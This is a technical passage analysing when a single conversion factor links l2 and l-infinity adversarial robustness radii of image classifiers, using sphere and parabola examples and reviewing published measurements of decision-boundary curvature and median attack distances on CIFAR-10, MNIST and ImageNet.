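Lemma 4 of *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) gives a rigorous bound of the same form for a boundary that is a circular arc of curvature κ in the slice under study, at distance r from the input. Along a direction at angle θ to the normal vector, the arc is at most 0.625·r·κ·tan²θ nearer than the tangent line and at most 2.25·r·κ·tan²θ farther away, as a share of the distance, provided that r·κ·tan²θ is no more than 0.2. The paper applies the lemma to random directions, which are almost at right angles to the normal vector, so tan²θ is around n. The sign direction of a dense normal vector is at only 37° to that vector,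 so the lemma allows more than 5,000 times as much curvature as for a random direction.

The average curvature over all directions can be badly misleading here. If a boundary bends in one tangent direction and is flat in the other 3070, its average curvature is 1/3071 of the curvature in the bent direction. The curvature along the line between the two boundary points will usually be about that small if the line is oriented at random, but it will equal the full curvature if the line runs along the bent direction.

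Burfitt and colleagues infer from the boundary's flatness in almost all directions that the two boundary points share a nearly flat piece. This inference is safe only if the line between the points is unrelated to the few curved directions. This might hold by chance for the sign direction, but an l∞ attacker can choose any corner of the cube and will prefer corners towards which the boundary bends.

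Their own application is more favourable than most because it involves a small r_2, and the required radius of curvature is proportional to r_2. The thickest layer they measured reaches 0.13 in l2 if the normal vectors are random, and a radius of curvature of 0.34 is then enough for 10% accuracy. For an image at l2 distance 1.39, which corresponds to an l∞ radius of 8/255 for a random plane, the same accuracy requires a radius of curvature of 3.6.

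### A spherical boundary

The conversion factor can be calculated exactly if the boundary is a sphere. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz et al., 2018) introduced a dataset whose two classes are concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, with inputs drawn uniformly from each. The sphere halfway between them has radius 1.15 and lies at l2 distance 0.15 from every input. Gilmer and colleagues mostly used 500 dimensions, but the numbers below are for n = 3072, to match CIFAR-10.

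For an input x on the inner sphere, the normal vector at the nearest boundary point has the direction of x itself. The best l∞ attack moves every coordinate away from zero by t and reaches the boundary when

1 + 2·‖x‖_1·t + n·t² = 1.15²

The coordinates of a typical input look like draws from a normal distribution, so ‖x‖_1 is about 44.2. Solving for t gives an l∞ radius of 0.00327 and a conversion factor of 45.8. The plane formula gives 44.2, an error of less than 4%, even though the boundary encloses the input.

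For an input on a coordinate axis, such as (1, 0, …, 0), ‖x‖_1 is 1. The l∞ radius is then 0.0099 and the conversion factor is 15.1, whereas the plane formula predicts an l∞ radius of 0.15 and a factor of 1.

The prediction fails because of the corners of the cube. If the boundary were the tangent plane, only the first coordinate would matter, and the cube would have to grow until one face met the plane, at a half-width of 0.15. The corners of that cube are 8.3 units from the input, but the spherical boundary is only 2.3 units across, so the corners pass through the sphere long before the face reaches the plane. The successful perturbation moves every coordinate by 0.0099, for an l2 length of 0.55, almost all of it parallel to the tangent plane.

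The formula for gentle bends doesn't work here because its correction term is about 200. The quadratic equation it came from still gives 14.7, close to the exact 15.1. The sparse normal vector therefore makes the curvature term dominate, but the second-order description of the boundary remains valid.

Sideways moves of this kind also help explain universal perturbations, single perturbations that fool a network on most images. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved that small ones exist if the boundary bends towards most images along a shared set of directions. Adding a random vector from that set can then move many different images across the boundary, even if the vector is almost parallel to the plane tangent to the boundary near each image.

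#### The same boundary from the other side

For an input on the outer sphere, the boundary bends away from it, so the plane formula's error changes sign. A typical input on this sphere has a conversion factor of 42.7. At the axis input (1.3, 0, …, 0), the factor is exactly 1 because the attacker changes only the first coordinate; changing any of the others would move the input farther from the centre.

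The two axis inputs, at 1 and 1.3, have the same nearest boundary point and the same normal vector, but the factor is 15.1 for one and 1 for the other. So if the normal vector is sparse, knowing it exactly is not enough to convert a radius between the two norms.

These cases also bound the conversion factor for boundaries that are not spheres. Fawzi and colleagues defined a boundary's curvature by the largest balls that fit on either side of it. Suppose that at the boundary point nearest to an input, a ball of radius 7.7·r_2 fits on each side, as it does in the sphere example. An l∞ perturbation that stays inside the ball on the input's side cannot change the label, and one that enters the ball on the other side must change it, so the l∞ radius lies between those for the two spherical boundaries. For every boundary that fits between such balls, the conversion factor is between 42.7 and 45.8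 if the normal vector is random, and can be anywhere from 1 to 15.1 if it lies along a coordinate axis.

#### A lower bound for each norm

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, derived upper and lower bounds on the l2 radius by approximating the network's loss with a quadratic function. Both bounds fall as the largest curvature of the loss rises. They note that bounds on l∞ perturbations follow from the general inequalities between norms. But for CIFAR-10 those inequalities only place the ratio of the l2 radius to the l∞ radius between 1 and 55.4, so they cannot determine a conversion factor.

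Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, instead proved a second-order bound for each norm directly. Let f be the difference between the two class scores, and let K measure how fast its gradient changes near the input. The radius is then at least the value R that solves

R = f / (‖∇f‖ + ½·K·R)

For l2, the bound uses the gradient's l2 norm, and K is the largest change in that norm per unit of l2 movement. For l∞, the bound uses the gradient's l1 norm, and K is the largest change in that norm when each pixel value may move by one unit. The bound is exact on the inner sphere in both norms if f is the squared boundary radius minus the squared length of the input.

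K is the same in both norms if the score curves along a single pixel axis, but n times as large in l∞ if it curves along a direction that involves all pixels equally. The curvature term depends on K·R², however, and R is much smaller in l∞. If the l∞ radius is smaller by the conversion factor of 44.2, curvature spread equally over all the pixels has 3072/44.2², or about 1.6, times as much effect in l∞ as in l2, while curvature confined to one pixel has about 1/2000 as much. Two networks with equal l2 curvature can therefore differ in how much curvature lowers their l∞ radii.

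### The parabola

The sphere has the same curvature everywhere, and nearly all of its inputs have nearly the same conversion factor. But for Göpfert and colleagues' parabola, x₂ = x₁², the l∞ distance depends on the position along the curve, even though all inputs lie at l2 distance 1. Four inputs show how this distance varies.

| Input | l2 radius | l∞ radius | Conversion factor | Factor of the touching line |
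|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (1.21, −0.46) | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (1.89, 0.55) | 1 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.34 |
| (0, 1.25) | 1 | 0.72 | 1.38 | 1.37 |

Below the tip of the parabola, the normal vector points along an axis and the two radii are equal, so the factor between them is 1. Where the curve rises at 45°, the normal vector's two entries are equal in magnitude and the factor reaches its maximum, √2. Farther up, the curve steepens, the normal vector turns towards the other axis, and the factor falls towards 1.

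The tangent line predicts all four conversion factors to within about 1%, even though the parabola's radius of curvature is only 0.5 at its tip. The factors therefore vary almost entirely because the normal vector turns along the curve, which changes the vector's density, and not because the boundary bends between the end points of the two perturbations. A boundary can be flat enough near every input for the tangent line to be accurate and still have no single conversion factor.

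In high dimensions, the normal vector can change direction substantially without its density changing much. The normal vectors of a sphere point in every direction, yet almost all of them have a density close to 0.80, because sparse directions are rare among random ones. This concentration does not occur in two dimensions.

Göpfert and colleagues gave another example with the same parabola but differently placed inputs, where the l1, l2 and l∞ robustness curves almost coincide. A conversion factor therefore depends on the inputs as well as the classifier, so one measured on test images may not apply to random points elsewhere in the input space.

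### The best boundary for each norm

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) used concentric spheres to study whether one boundary can be best in both norms. For each norm, they defined the decision axis as the set of points equally far from the two classes. In l2, this is the sphere halfway between them. According to their Theorem 1, the l∞ decision axis is a different surface, and its smallest l2 distance to the data is O(1/√d) times that of the halfway sphere, where d is the dimension.

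The proof starts at the north pole of the inner sphere, the input (0, …, 0, 1). Place a small cube outside the sphere so that the centre of one face touches the pole, then enlarge the cube until its far corners touch the outer sphere. The centre of the cube is now equally far from both spheres in l∞, so it lies on the l∞ decision axis. If the half-width is Δ, a far corner has one coordinate equal to 1 + 2Δ and n − 1 coordinates of size Δ. Since the corner lies on the outer sphere,

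(n − 1)·Δ² + (1 + 2Δ)² = 1.3²

For n = 3072, this gives Δ = 0.0143, so the l∞ decision axis comes within 0.0143 of the pole in l2, while the halfway sphere stays 0.15 away. As with the earlier axis input, this happens because the pole has a sparse normal vector and the corners of the cube extend far to the side.

This is compatible with a typical factor of about 45, because the theorem concerns the smallest distance over all inputs, and the pole alone makes that distance small. If inputs are uniform on the sphere, the probability that any of the 3072 coordinates exceeds 0.5 in absolute value is below 10⁻¹⁸⁰. For a typical input, the l∞ decision axis is almost as far away in l2 as the halfway sphere.

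| Boundary | Input on the inner sphere | l2 radius | l∞ radius | Conversion factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway sphere | Typical | 0.15 | 0.0033 | 45.8 |
| Halfway sphere | Pole | 0.15 | 0.0099 | 15.1 |
| l∞ decision axis | Typical | 0.145 | 0.0032 | about 45 |
| l∞ decision axis | Pole | at most 0.0143 | 0.0073 | at most 2 |

Both boundaries have nearly the random-plane factor at typical inputs but depart from it at the pole. The theorem therefore rules out a factor that holds at every input, but not one that holds at almost all inputs.

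Khoury and Hadfield-Menell drew the stronger conclusion that there is a provable trade-off and no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms. Their example doesn't support this if robustness means the smallest distance from the boundary to any input, which is the measure they use. Consider the two inputs, one on each sphere, whose coordinates are all equal and positive. They are 0.3/√n, or 0.0054, apart in l∞, so any boundary that separates them must come within 0.0027 of one of them. The halfway sphere is at least 0.15 from every input in l2, so it is at least 0.15/√n, or 0.0027, from every input in l∞. It therefore achieves the best possible worst case in both norms. The theorem shows that a boundary chosen to be halfway in l∞ may be poor in l2, but it doesn't show that l∞ robustness must reduce l2 robustness.

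They also offered the theorem as an explanation for an earlier result on handwritten digits, in which a network trained against l∞ attacks kept only 35% accuracy under l2 attacks. But accuracy is an average over test images, so a result about the single worst input can't by itself explain why most images fail, unless digit images are more like the pole than like typical points on a sphere.

In experiments on the spheres, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found, as they had predicted, that networks trained with a robust l∞ loss became less robust in l2 as the dimension grew. But a trained network need not reproduce either ideal boundary. Gilmer and colleagues trained an undefended network on their 500-dimensional spheres, and it made no errors on 20 million random test points. In a random two-dimensional slice, its boundary was close to the halfway circle. In a slice containing an adversarial direction,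 the boundary was severely warped, and the network confidently assigned some points at distance 2 or more from the centre to the inner sphere. Random slices alone would have suggested a boundary with the conversion factors in the table.

### Conditions for a constant factor

A single conversion factor holds approximately for a network and a set of inputs if the following conditions are met at nearly every input:

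1. The boundary is nearly flat over the whole region that the smallest l2 and l∞ perturbations span. In the second-order approximation, ½·k·r_2·(1/density² − 1) must be small. Because the attacker may choose another corner of the cube, this has to hold for the directions towards which the boundary bends most, not only for the sign direction.
2. The normal vector is dense. Otherwise the end points of the two perturbations may be many times r_2 apart, and few curved boundaries stay flat over such a distance. An exactly flat boundary doesn't need this condition.
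3. The density of the normal vector is similar from input to input. The parabola satisfies the other two conditions well enough for the plane formula to work at each input, but fails this one.

Limits on curvature and density bound the conversion factor. Suppose that for every image in a CIFAR-10 test set, the density is between 0.75 and 0.85, and balls of radius 7.7·r_2 fit on both sides of the boundary at the point nearest the image. The sphere equations then put every conversion factor between 39.3 and 48.3. With the random-plane constant, one could predict the network's l2 robustness curve from its l∞ curve to within about 11% of the budget. The same constant would work for a second network only if that network's densities lay in the same range, which flatness alone does not ensure.

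With ten classes, the conditions apply separately to the boundary between an image's class and each competing class. Fawzi and colleagues separate these boundaries because the overall decision boundary has sharp edges where two of them meet, even for a linear classifier. The edges have little effect on the conversion factor, because the factor for the image still lies between the factors for the competing classes, as it does with flat boundaries. Distant classes don't affect it either, since a class can determine the l∞ radius only if its l2 distance is less than r_2 divided by the density for the nearest class, or about 1.25·r_2 for a random normal vector. The smallest l2 and l∞ perturbations can therefore reach different pieces of the boundary without changing the conversion factor much, as long as those pieces have similar densities.

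## Measured curvature of decision boundaries near images

Near photographs, a trained network's decision boundary is almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. Burfitt and colleagues cited this finding when they inferred that the smallest l2 and l∞ perturbations reach the same nearly flat piece of the boundary. But the perturbations that fool a network overlap with the curved directions much more than random directions do, so the boundary may still curve between the two points where the perturbations meet it.

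### Computing curvature from second derivatives

Let z be a point on the boundary between an image's class and a competing class, and let F be the competing class's score minus the score of the image's own class. F is zero everywhere on the boundary, and its gradient ∇F at z is the normal vector. The Hessian H, the table of all second derivatives of F, describes how the gradient changes around z. For a direction v of length 1 in the tangent plane, the boundary's curvature is

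κ(v) = vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖

A positive value means that the boundary bends towards the image. At a small sideways distance s from z, the boundary is about ½·κ·s² closer to the image than the tangent plane is. For the halfway sphere of radius 1.15, F is ‖x‖² − 1.15². Its Hessian is twice the identity matrix and its gradient has length 2 × 1.15, so the curvature is 1/1.15, or about 0.87, in every direction.

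For a CIFAR-10 image, the tangent plane to the decision boundary has 3071 perpendicular principal directions, each with its own principal curvature. The curvature along any other line in the plane is an average of these values, weighted by the squared cosine of the line's angle to each principal direction. The boundary is therefore nearly flat along a line that runs mostly in flat directions, even if it bends sharply in others.

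The principal curvatures are the eigenvalues of PHP/‖∇F‖, where P is the projection that removes the component along the normal vector. The full Hessian has over nine million entries, so researchers usually avoid building it. Instead, they compute the gradient at two points a short distance h apart and divide the difference by h, which approximates the Hessian's effect along the direction between the points.

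The design of a deep network does not force its decision boundary to be flat. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) showed that in networks with random weights, the boundary's curvature can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Whether trained networks have flat boundaries near images therefore has to be measured.

### The 2017 measurements

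In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured the curvature of the decision boundaries of two convolutional networks, LeNet and Network in Network (NiN), trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 1,000 validation images, they found the boundary point nearest to the image in l2 and computed all the principal curvatures there. On average, the large majority were close to zero, and a few were clearly positive or negative. Burfitt and colleagues cite the 2018 conference version, *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*.

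The researchers then tested whether the boundary curves most along the same directions near different images. They collected the directions of greatest curvature near 100 training images and extracted those common to these images. Near 1,000 unseen images, the boundary also curved far more along these common directions than along random ones. The directions of greatest curvature looked like small striped patches, similar to edge-detecting filters.

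The 200 most curved shared directions span a subspace with 6.5% of the input space's dimensions. Fawzi and colleagues projected several kinds of vector onto this subspace and reported the length of each projection as a fraction of the vector's length. Squaring that fraction gives the share of the vector's squared length that lies in the subspace.

| Vector | LeNet | NiN | Share of squared length |
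|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Difference between two photographs | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1% |
| Brightness gradient of the image | 0.22 | 0.24 | 5–6% |
| Smallest l2 perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 | 36–41% |

Adversarial perturbations have about six times as much of their squared length in the curved subspace as random vectors do, although more than half of their squared length lies outside it. Noise confined to the subspace also changed LeNet's predictions much more often than equally strong noise outside it.

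This finding matters most for the 2026 claim. The boundary is flat in most directions, but attacks use directions that change the network's answer, and those are disproportionately curved. If the line between the l2 and l∞ boundary points overlapped with the subspace as much as the adversarial perturbations do, the boundary would curve about six times as much along that line as along a random one, assuming that the curvature within the subspace is evenly spread and all of one sign.

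However, the table does not measure that line. An image's smallest l2 perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so it is never one of the directions in which the boundary curves at that point. Its overlap with the subspace means it resembles directions in which the boundary curves near *other* images. The line between the two boundary points runs along the tangent plane, and its overlap with the subspace could be larger or smaller.

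### Which way the boundary bends

The 2017 study also found that the curvature is lopsided. According to its text, the average curvature near natural images is negative, so the boundary bends away from the image on balance. (Its table of results has the signs the other way round, with a positive average for 97% of LeNet's boundary points and 94% of NiN's. Later measurements support the text.)

The conversion factor depends on the sign of the curvature. For a CIFAR-10 image whose boundary has a random normal vector, the plane formula gives a factor of 44.2. A boundary that bends towards the image can raise this to at most 55.4, because no factor can exceed √n. A boundary that bends away can lower it to about 15, but no further, because the smallest l2 perturbation still crosses the boundary and its largest entry is about a fifteenth of its length. If curvature makes the plane formula inaccurate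 for a dense normal vector, any large errors will therefore be overestimates of the factor.

Fawzi and colleagues used the lopsidedness to detect attacks. A boundary that bends away from the original image bends towards the perturbed image just across it, so the average curvature changes sign. On GoogLeNet, a larger network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, a test based on this sign detected perturbed images with more than 95% accuracy. The accuracy fell when the perturbations were two or five times as long. Curvature at one point describes the boundary only near that point. This is also a problem for conversion factors, because the l2 and l∞ boundary points are about 0.76·r_2 apart even when the normal vector is random.

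### Networks made of flat pieces

Most image networks, including most of those Burfitt and colleagues trained, use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The scores of such a network are piecewise linear, so its decision boundary consists of flat facets that meet at creases. Every second derivative is zero within a facet, and all the bending is at the creases, where the second derivatives don't exist.

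An exact calculation would therefore find zero curvature at almost every point of a ReLU network's boundary, whatever the boundary's overall shape. Under the inscribed-ball definition that Fawzi and colleagues used in their 2016 theory, however, the curvature at a crease is infinite, because no ball fits into its sharp side.

The useful measure of curvature is how much the boundary's normal vector turns over a given distance. If a boundary turns by 1° at each crease and the creases are 0.02 apart, it behaves over longer distances like a curve with a radius of 1.15. That is flat enough for the plane formula if the image is 0.1 from the boundary and the normal vector is random. It is not flat enough if the image is 1.39 away, where the formula is accurate to within 10% only if the radius is at least 3.6.

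Finite differences can measure this turning if the step h is long enough to cross many creases. In their 2018 study of curvature regularization, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose a finite step for this reason, noting that the exact Hessian of a ReLU network's scores is zero. A curvature value for a ReLU network is therefore hard to interpret without its step length. For conversion factors, the natural step length is the distance between the two boundary points.

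Burfitt and colleagues also relied on Weyl's formula, which assumes a smooth surface. They expect a ReLU network's boundary to approximate one, and acknowledge that an explicit formula for piecewise-linear surfaces is harder to derive. They suggest that comparing layers of different thickness might one day measure curvature too. But for a layer that covers both sides of a boundary, the first correction in Weyl's formula depends on products of two different principal curvatures. It is zero for a surface that bends in only one direction, such as a cylinder, so this method could miss strong curvature in a single direction.

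### Universal perturbations and class features

In their 2017 analysis of universal perturbations, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested whether trained networks have the shared curved directions that their theorem requires. They averaged the Hessians at the boundary points of 100 training images and took the subspace spanned by the directions with the largest positive curvature. For LeNet on CIFAR-10, the boundary also bent towards unseen images along most directions in this subspace, as long as it had few dimensions.

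They then drew random vectors from the subspace and scaled them to a fifth of the length that ordinary random noise needs to fool the network on most images. Perturbations from the best subspaces fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of the validation images. An earlier algorithm achieved a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 training images. A subspace built from the normal vectors alone, with no information about curvature, did much worse.

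The earlier algorithm tries only to change the classifier's answer and does not look for curvature. Yet when the researchers plotted slices of the boundary along the perturbations it had found, the boundary bent strongly towards the image, whereas slices along random directions were nearly flat. An attack can therefore find the curved directions without being designed to search for them.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, explained why attacks tend to follow the directions in which the decision boundary is most curved. For each class, they averaged the Hessians at boundary points between that class and others, extracted the most curved directions, and moved images along them. Moving far enough along a positively curved direction caused most images to be classified as that class. For one CIFAR-10 network, adding a faint diamond-striped pattern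 caused a deer to be classified as a frog, and the pattern had much the same effect on other images. Moving along negatively curved directions took images out of the class, and moving along flat directions had almost no effect on the scores.

Jetley and colleagues next kept only the images' components along selected directions. A few highly curved directions were often enough for the network to classify the images nearly as well as before, while the flattest directions were of little use. So the curved directions are features the network uses to distinguish classes, and an attack must change those features to change the classification.

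The same study projected perturbations from DeepFool, which looks for the smallest l2 perturbation, and from FGSM, which works in l∞, onto the same curved subspaces. Both kinds had large components in the subspaces that mattered most for classification. This is some evidence for a common geometry, since attacks in both norms exploit the same small set of features.

It still doesn't determine the projection of the line between the two boundary points onto the curved subspace. If the normal vector has a density of 0.80 and both perturbations have a projection of 0.64 onto that subspace, the line's projection could be anything from about 0.2 to above 0.9, depending on how the two perturbations differ within the subspace.

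Another reason for caution is that the algorithm Jetley and colleagues published uses the whole Hessian, without first removing the component along the normal vector. If a score rises faster and faster as an image moves straight across the boundary, the Hessian has a large entry in that direction even if the boundary is flat. Some of their "curved" directions may therefore be normal vectors, which adversarial perturbations follow by definition.

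### Curvature of the loss

The 2018 study by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature of the network's loss at the image, rather than the curvature of the boundary. They fine-tuned ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, for 20 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, using images perturbed with DeepFool. Averaged over 100 test images, the loss had a few large curvatures before fine-tuning and much smaller ones after. Slices of the decision boundary along random directions also became flatter.

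Over 1,000 test images, the cosine between the gradient of the loss and its most curved direction averaged 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after. Two random vectors would have a cosine of about 0.02. The high cosine after fine-tuning suggests that attacks on the more robust network run along the loss's most curved direction, but it doesn't imply that the boundary is curved. For a two-class linear classifier with the usual logistic loss, the boundary is a plane, yet the cosine is exactly 1 because the loss curves only along the normal vector. A cosine near 1 is therefore expected from a nearly flat boundary, so loss curvature can't be used to measure boundary curvature.

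The accuracies in the study better indicate how flat the boundary is at the scale of an l∞ attack. If a two-class classifier has a flat boundary, FGSM's single step is already the best possible l∞ attack, so extra steps don't improve it. The researchers attacked both versions of the network with an l∞ budget of 4/255.

| Attack | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
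| FGSM, one step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool for l∞ | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Before fine-tuning, 38% of images withstood the single step, but almost none withstood 20 steps, so the gradient at the image predicted the boundary poorly over a distance of 4/255. After fine-tuning, the one-step and 20-step results differed by only 4 points, so the network behaved almost linearly over the same distance. Formulas that treat the boundary as a plane should therefore work better at this distance for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones.

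To test whether low curvature causes robustness, the researchers also trained networks to have low curvature without showing them any adversarial images. Their regulariser, CURE, penalises changes in the gradient when the image moves a short way in the direction of the gradient's signs. They chose this direction because they were testing l∞ robustness, but using the plain gradient gave almost identical results. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, CURE raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A wider network reached 41.4% with CURE and 45.8% with adversarial training.

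Of these measurements, the penalty in CURE comes closest to measuring curvature along an l∞ direction. During training, it fell as l∞ robustness rose. But it applies to the loss at the image, and it includes changes in the gradient along the normal vector, which don't bend the boundary.

### Fifty directions around each image

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, made the most detailed measurements so far. They used ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two networks, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. They replaced the ReLUs with exponential linear units (ELUs), which curve smoothly for negative inputs, so that second derivatives would not vanish. This had little effect on accuracy.

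For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, the researchers searched for the smallest l2 perturbation that changed the model's classification. They then repeated the search, requiring each new perturbation to be orthogonal to all the previous ones, for up to 50 perturbations per image. They also sampled 100 random directions in the subspaces spanned by these perturbations and located the decision boundary along each.

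Their accuracy figures for ResNet-50 can be converted into the share of images whose decision boundary lies within a given l2 distance along the first and the tenth direction.

| l2 distance | Ordinary, first | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarially trained, first | Adversarially trained, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
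| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

The distance grew slowly with each added direction, especially for the first few, and it usually changed smoothly between them. Paiton and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions around an image rather than isolated points or sharp spikes.

The search found 50 directions for every CIFAR-10 image. If the boundaries were flat, as in a linear ten-class classifier, an exact search would find at most nine, because nine planes surround each class and every remaining direction would run parallel to all of them. Unless the search was very inexact, the boundaries must therefore bend towards the image in dozens of directions. They could still be flat in most directions, since 50 is less than 2% of the 3072 input dimensions.

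The distances also give a rough estimate of the boundary's curvature. Suppose an image of the ordinary network is 0.1 from the boundary in the first direction and 0.25 in the tenth, and both directions lead to the same class. The boundary then has to curve toward the image by 0.1 over a sideways distance of 0.25, which requires an average radius of curvature of about 0.31, or 3.1 times r_2. If the line between the l2 and l∞ boundary points ran along such a direction, the conversion factor for a random normal vector would be about 9% higher than the plane formula gives.

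For the adversarially trained network, typical distances might be 1 and 2. The radius is then 2, so the boundary is much flatter in absolute terms. But the radius is only twice r_2, so the plane formula's error rises to about 14%. Adversarial training flattens the boundary and also moves it away from the image, and the formula's accuracy depends on both. Less bending would suffice if the two directions led to different classes. This is quite likely, because adversarial training of ResNet-50 increased the variety of classes found near an image for eight of the ten classes.

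#### Curvature in the adversarial subspaces

Paiton and colleagues measured the principal curvatures at the boundary points of the first ten directions for 50 of the images. They found both positive and negative curvature at every point. Curvature was notably larger within the subspaces spanned by the adversarial directions than within random subspaces. Adversarial training reduced curvature, and the difference was much clearer in the adversarial subspaces than in the random ones, so sampling only random directions would have missed most of the effect.

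The average curvature was also larger near adversarial boundary points than at boundary points between two test images. Burfitt and colleagues measured boundary volume in both of these regions and over the whole input space. The evidence for flatness covers the two regions but not the whole space.

For ordinary networks, the average curvature tended to be negative, both over all directions and within the adversarial subspaces, which matches the text of the 2017 study. Yet the boundary is close enough to the image that 50 perpendicular directions reach it. So the average curvature at a boundary point can have one sign while the boundary bends the other way over a longer distance. Local curvature alone can't determine a conversion factor if the two boundary points are so far apart that the boundary changes shape between them.

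The search gives only an upper bound on each distance. The sampled distances leave out directions in which the boundary lies outside the permitted brightness range, which account for up to 60% of directions for the ordinary network. The curvature comparison for WideResNet-70-16 uses only ten images.

### Corrections to the earlier estimates

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier studies used incorrect curvature formulas. They tested the formulas on spheres of radius r, where every principal curvature should equal 1/r. The average error was often large for both Poole and colleagues' formula and one from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis. Their own formula, which describes the boundary as the graph of a function with one fewer dimension, was accurate to many decimal places.

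The criticism of Poole and colleagues' formula is weaker than the listed errors make it seem. In n dimensions, every listed error equals 1/(r·n), which is the error that results if the formula gets n − 1 curvatures exactly right and also returns one extra zero, for the normal direction. With 3072 dimensions, the extra zero makes no practical difference.

The errors for the thesis formula are as high as 150,000. A program that subtracted the squared length of the gradient from every entry of the identity matrix would produce the same errors, to the two digits given. The correct formula subtracts the matrix ∇F∇Fᵀ, so the errors probably come from a mistake in the test.

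The thesis's formula for the projection P has a flaw, and Fawzi and colleagues printed the same formula in 2017. Subtracting ∇F∇Fᵀ removes the normal direction only if the gradient has length 1. Otherwise, the second derivative along the normal vector appears in the result as a false principal curvature, though the true curvatures stay correct. If the code followed the printed formula, some of the 200 "curved" directions could be normal vectors, and the overlaps of 0.64 and 0.60 would be too high. The 2017 study describes P as a projection onto the tangent plane, so its code may well have rescaled the gradient first. The 2026 measurements, which don't depend on that projection, also showed more curvature in adversarial subspaces than in random ones.

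### The missing measurement

All the boundary points in these studies come from l2 searches or from lines between images. No study appears to have measured curvature at the points that the smallest l∞ perturbations reach, or along the line from those points to the l2 ones. One could do this with little compute by finding both perturbations for each image and comparing the boundary's normal vectors at their end points. On a flat boundary the two vectors are parallel, and the angle between them gives the average bend between the two points, even for a ReLU network.

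Without it, "flat in almost all directions" is only weak support for the 2026 claim. It would justify treating the boundary as straight along a randomly chosen line, but attacks tend to use the features along which the boundary curves. It isn't evidence against the claim either, because the line between the two boundary points may not follow those features.

Curvature is probably a modest problem for Burfitt and colleagues' purpose, because their layer reaches only about 0.13 in l2. Even if the line ran along a direction with a radius of 0.31, as in the estimate for the ordinary ResNet-50, the plane formula would be wrong by only about 12%. The usual l∞ budget of 8/255 reaches more than ten times as far, so there is no similar reason to expect a small error there.

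Even if the boundary is flat near every image, the conversion factor between l2 and l-infinity distances is constant only if the density of the normal vector is stable from image to image. None of the curvature studies measured that density. Measuring both distances at the same images would show whether the factor is stable on trained networks.

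## Distances measured in both norms on the same network

On CIFAR-10, the typical l2 radius is 17 to 19 times the typical l∞ radius for two networks trained against l∞ attacks, and 38 times for a network trained against l2 attacks, so no single constant can convert results between the norms for all networks. The published tables give medians over many images instead of both distances for each image, which makes it harder to tell whether the ratio is stable from image to image within one network.

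### Medians from minimum-norm attacks

These factors come from dividing the medians in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), which introduced the FMN attack and compared it with four older attacks on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The researchers ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image, with different settings or starting points, and kept the smallest perturbation. Images that the network already misclassified counted as distance zero, so the median is the budget at which an attacker can make the network misclassify half of the test images.

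Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, had earlier measured median l2 distances for six networks, including an undefended ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For l∞ they reported only accuracy at a single budget, chosen to bring accuracy near 50%. The ResNet-50 kept 37% accuracy at a budget of 0.0006, so its median l∞ distance must be below that.

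The table uses the smallest median that any attack achieved. Its last two rows come from Brendel and colleagues, and the rest from the FMN paper. The last column would be 0.80 for a random plane.

| Data | Network's training | Median r_2 | Median r_∞ | Ratio | Ratio / √n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 1.41 | 0.134 | 10.5 | 0.38 |
| MNIST | Adversarial, l∞ | 1.23 | 0.330 | 3.7 | 0.13 |
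| MNIST | Certified defence, l∞ | 0.79 | 0.402 | 2.0 | 0.07 |
| MNIST | Adversarial, l2 | 2.50 | 0.226 | 11.1 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, l∞ | 0.61 | 0.032 | 19.1 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, l∞, with extra unlabelled images | 0.69 | 0.040 | 17.3 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, l2 | 0.91 | 0.024 | 37.9 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | Logit pairing, a variant of l∞ adversarial training | 0.09 | below 0.0015 | above 60 | above 0.54 |
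| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | Ordinary | 0.13 | below 0.0006 | above 217 | above 0.56 |

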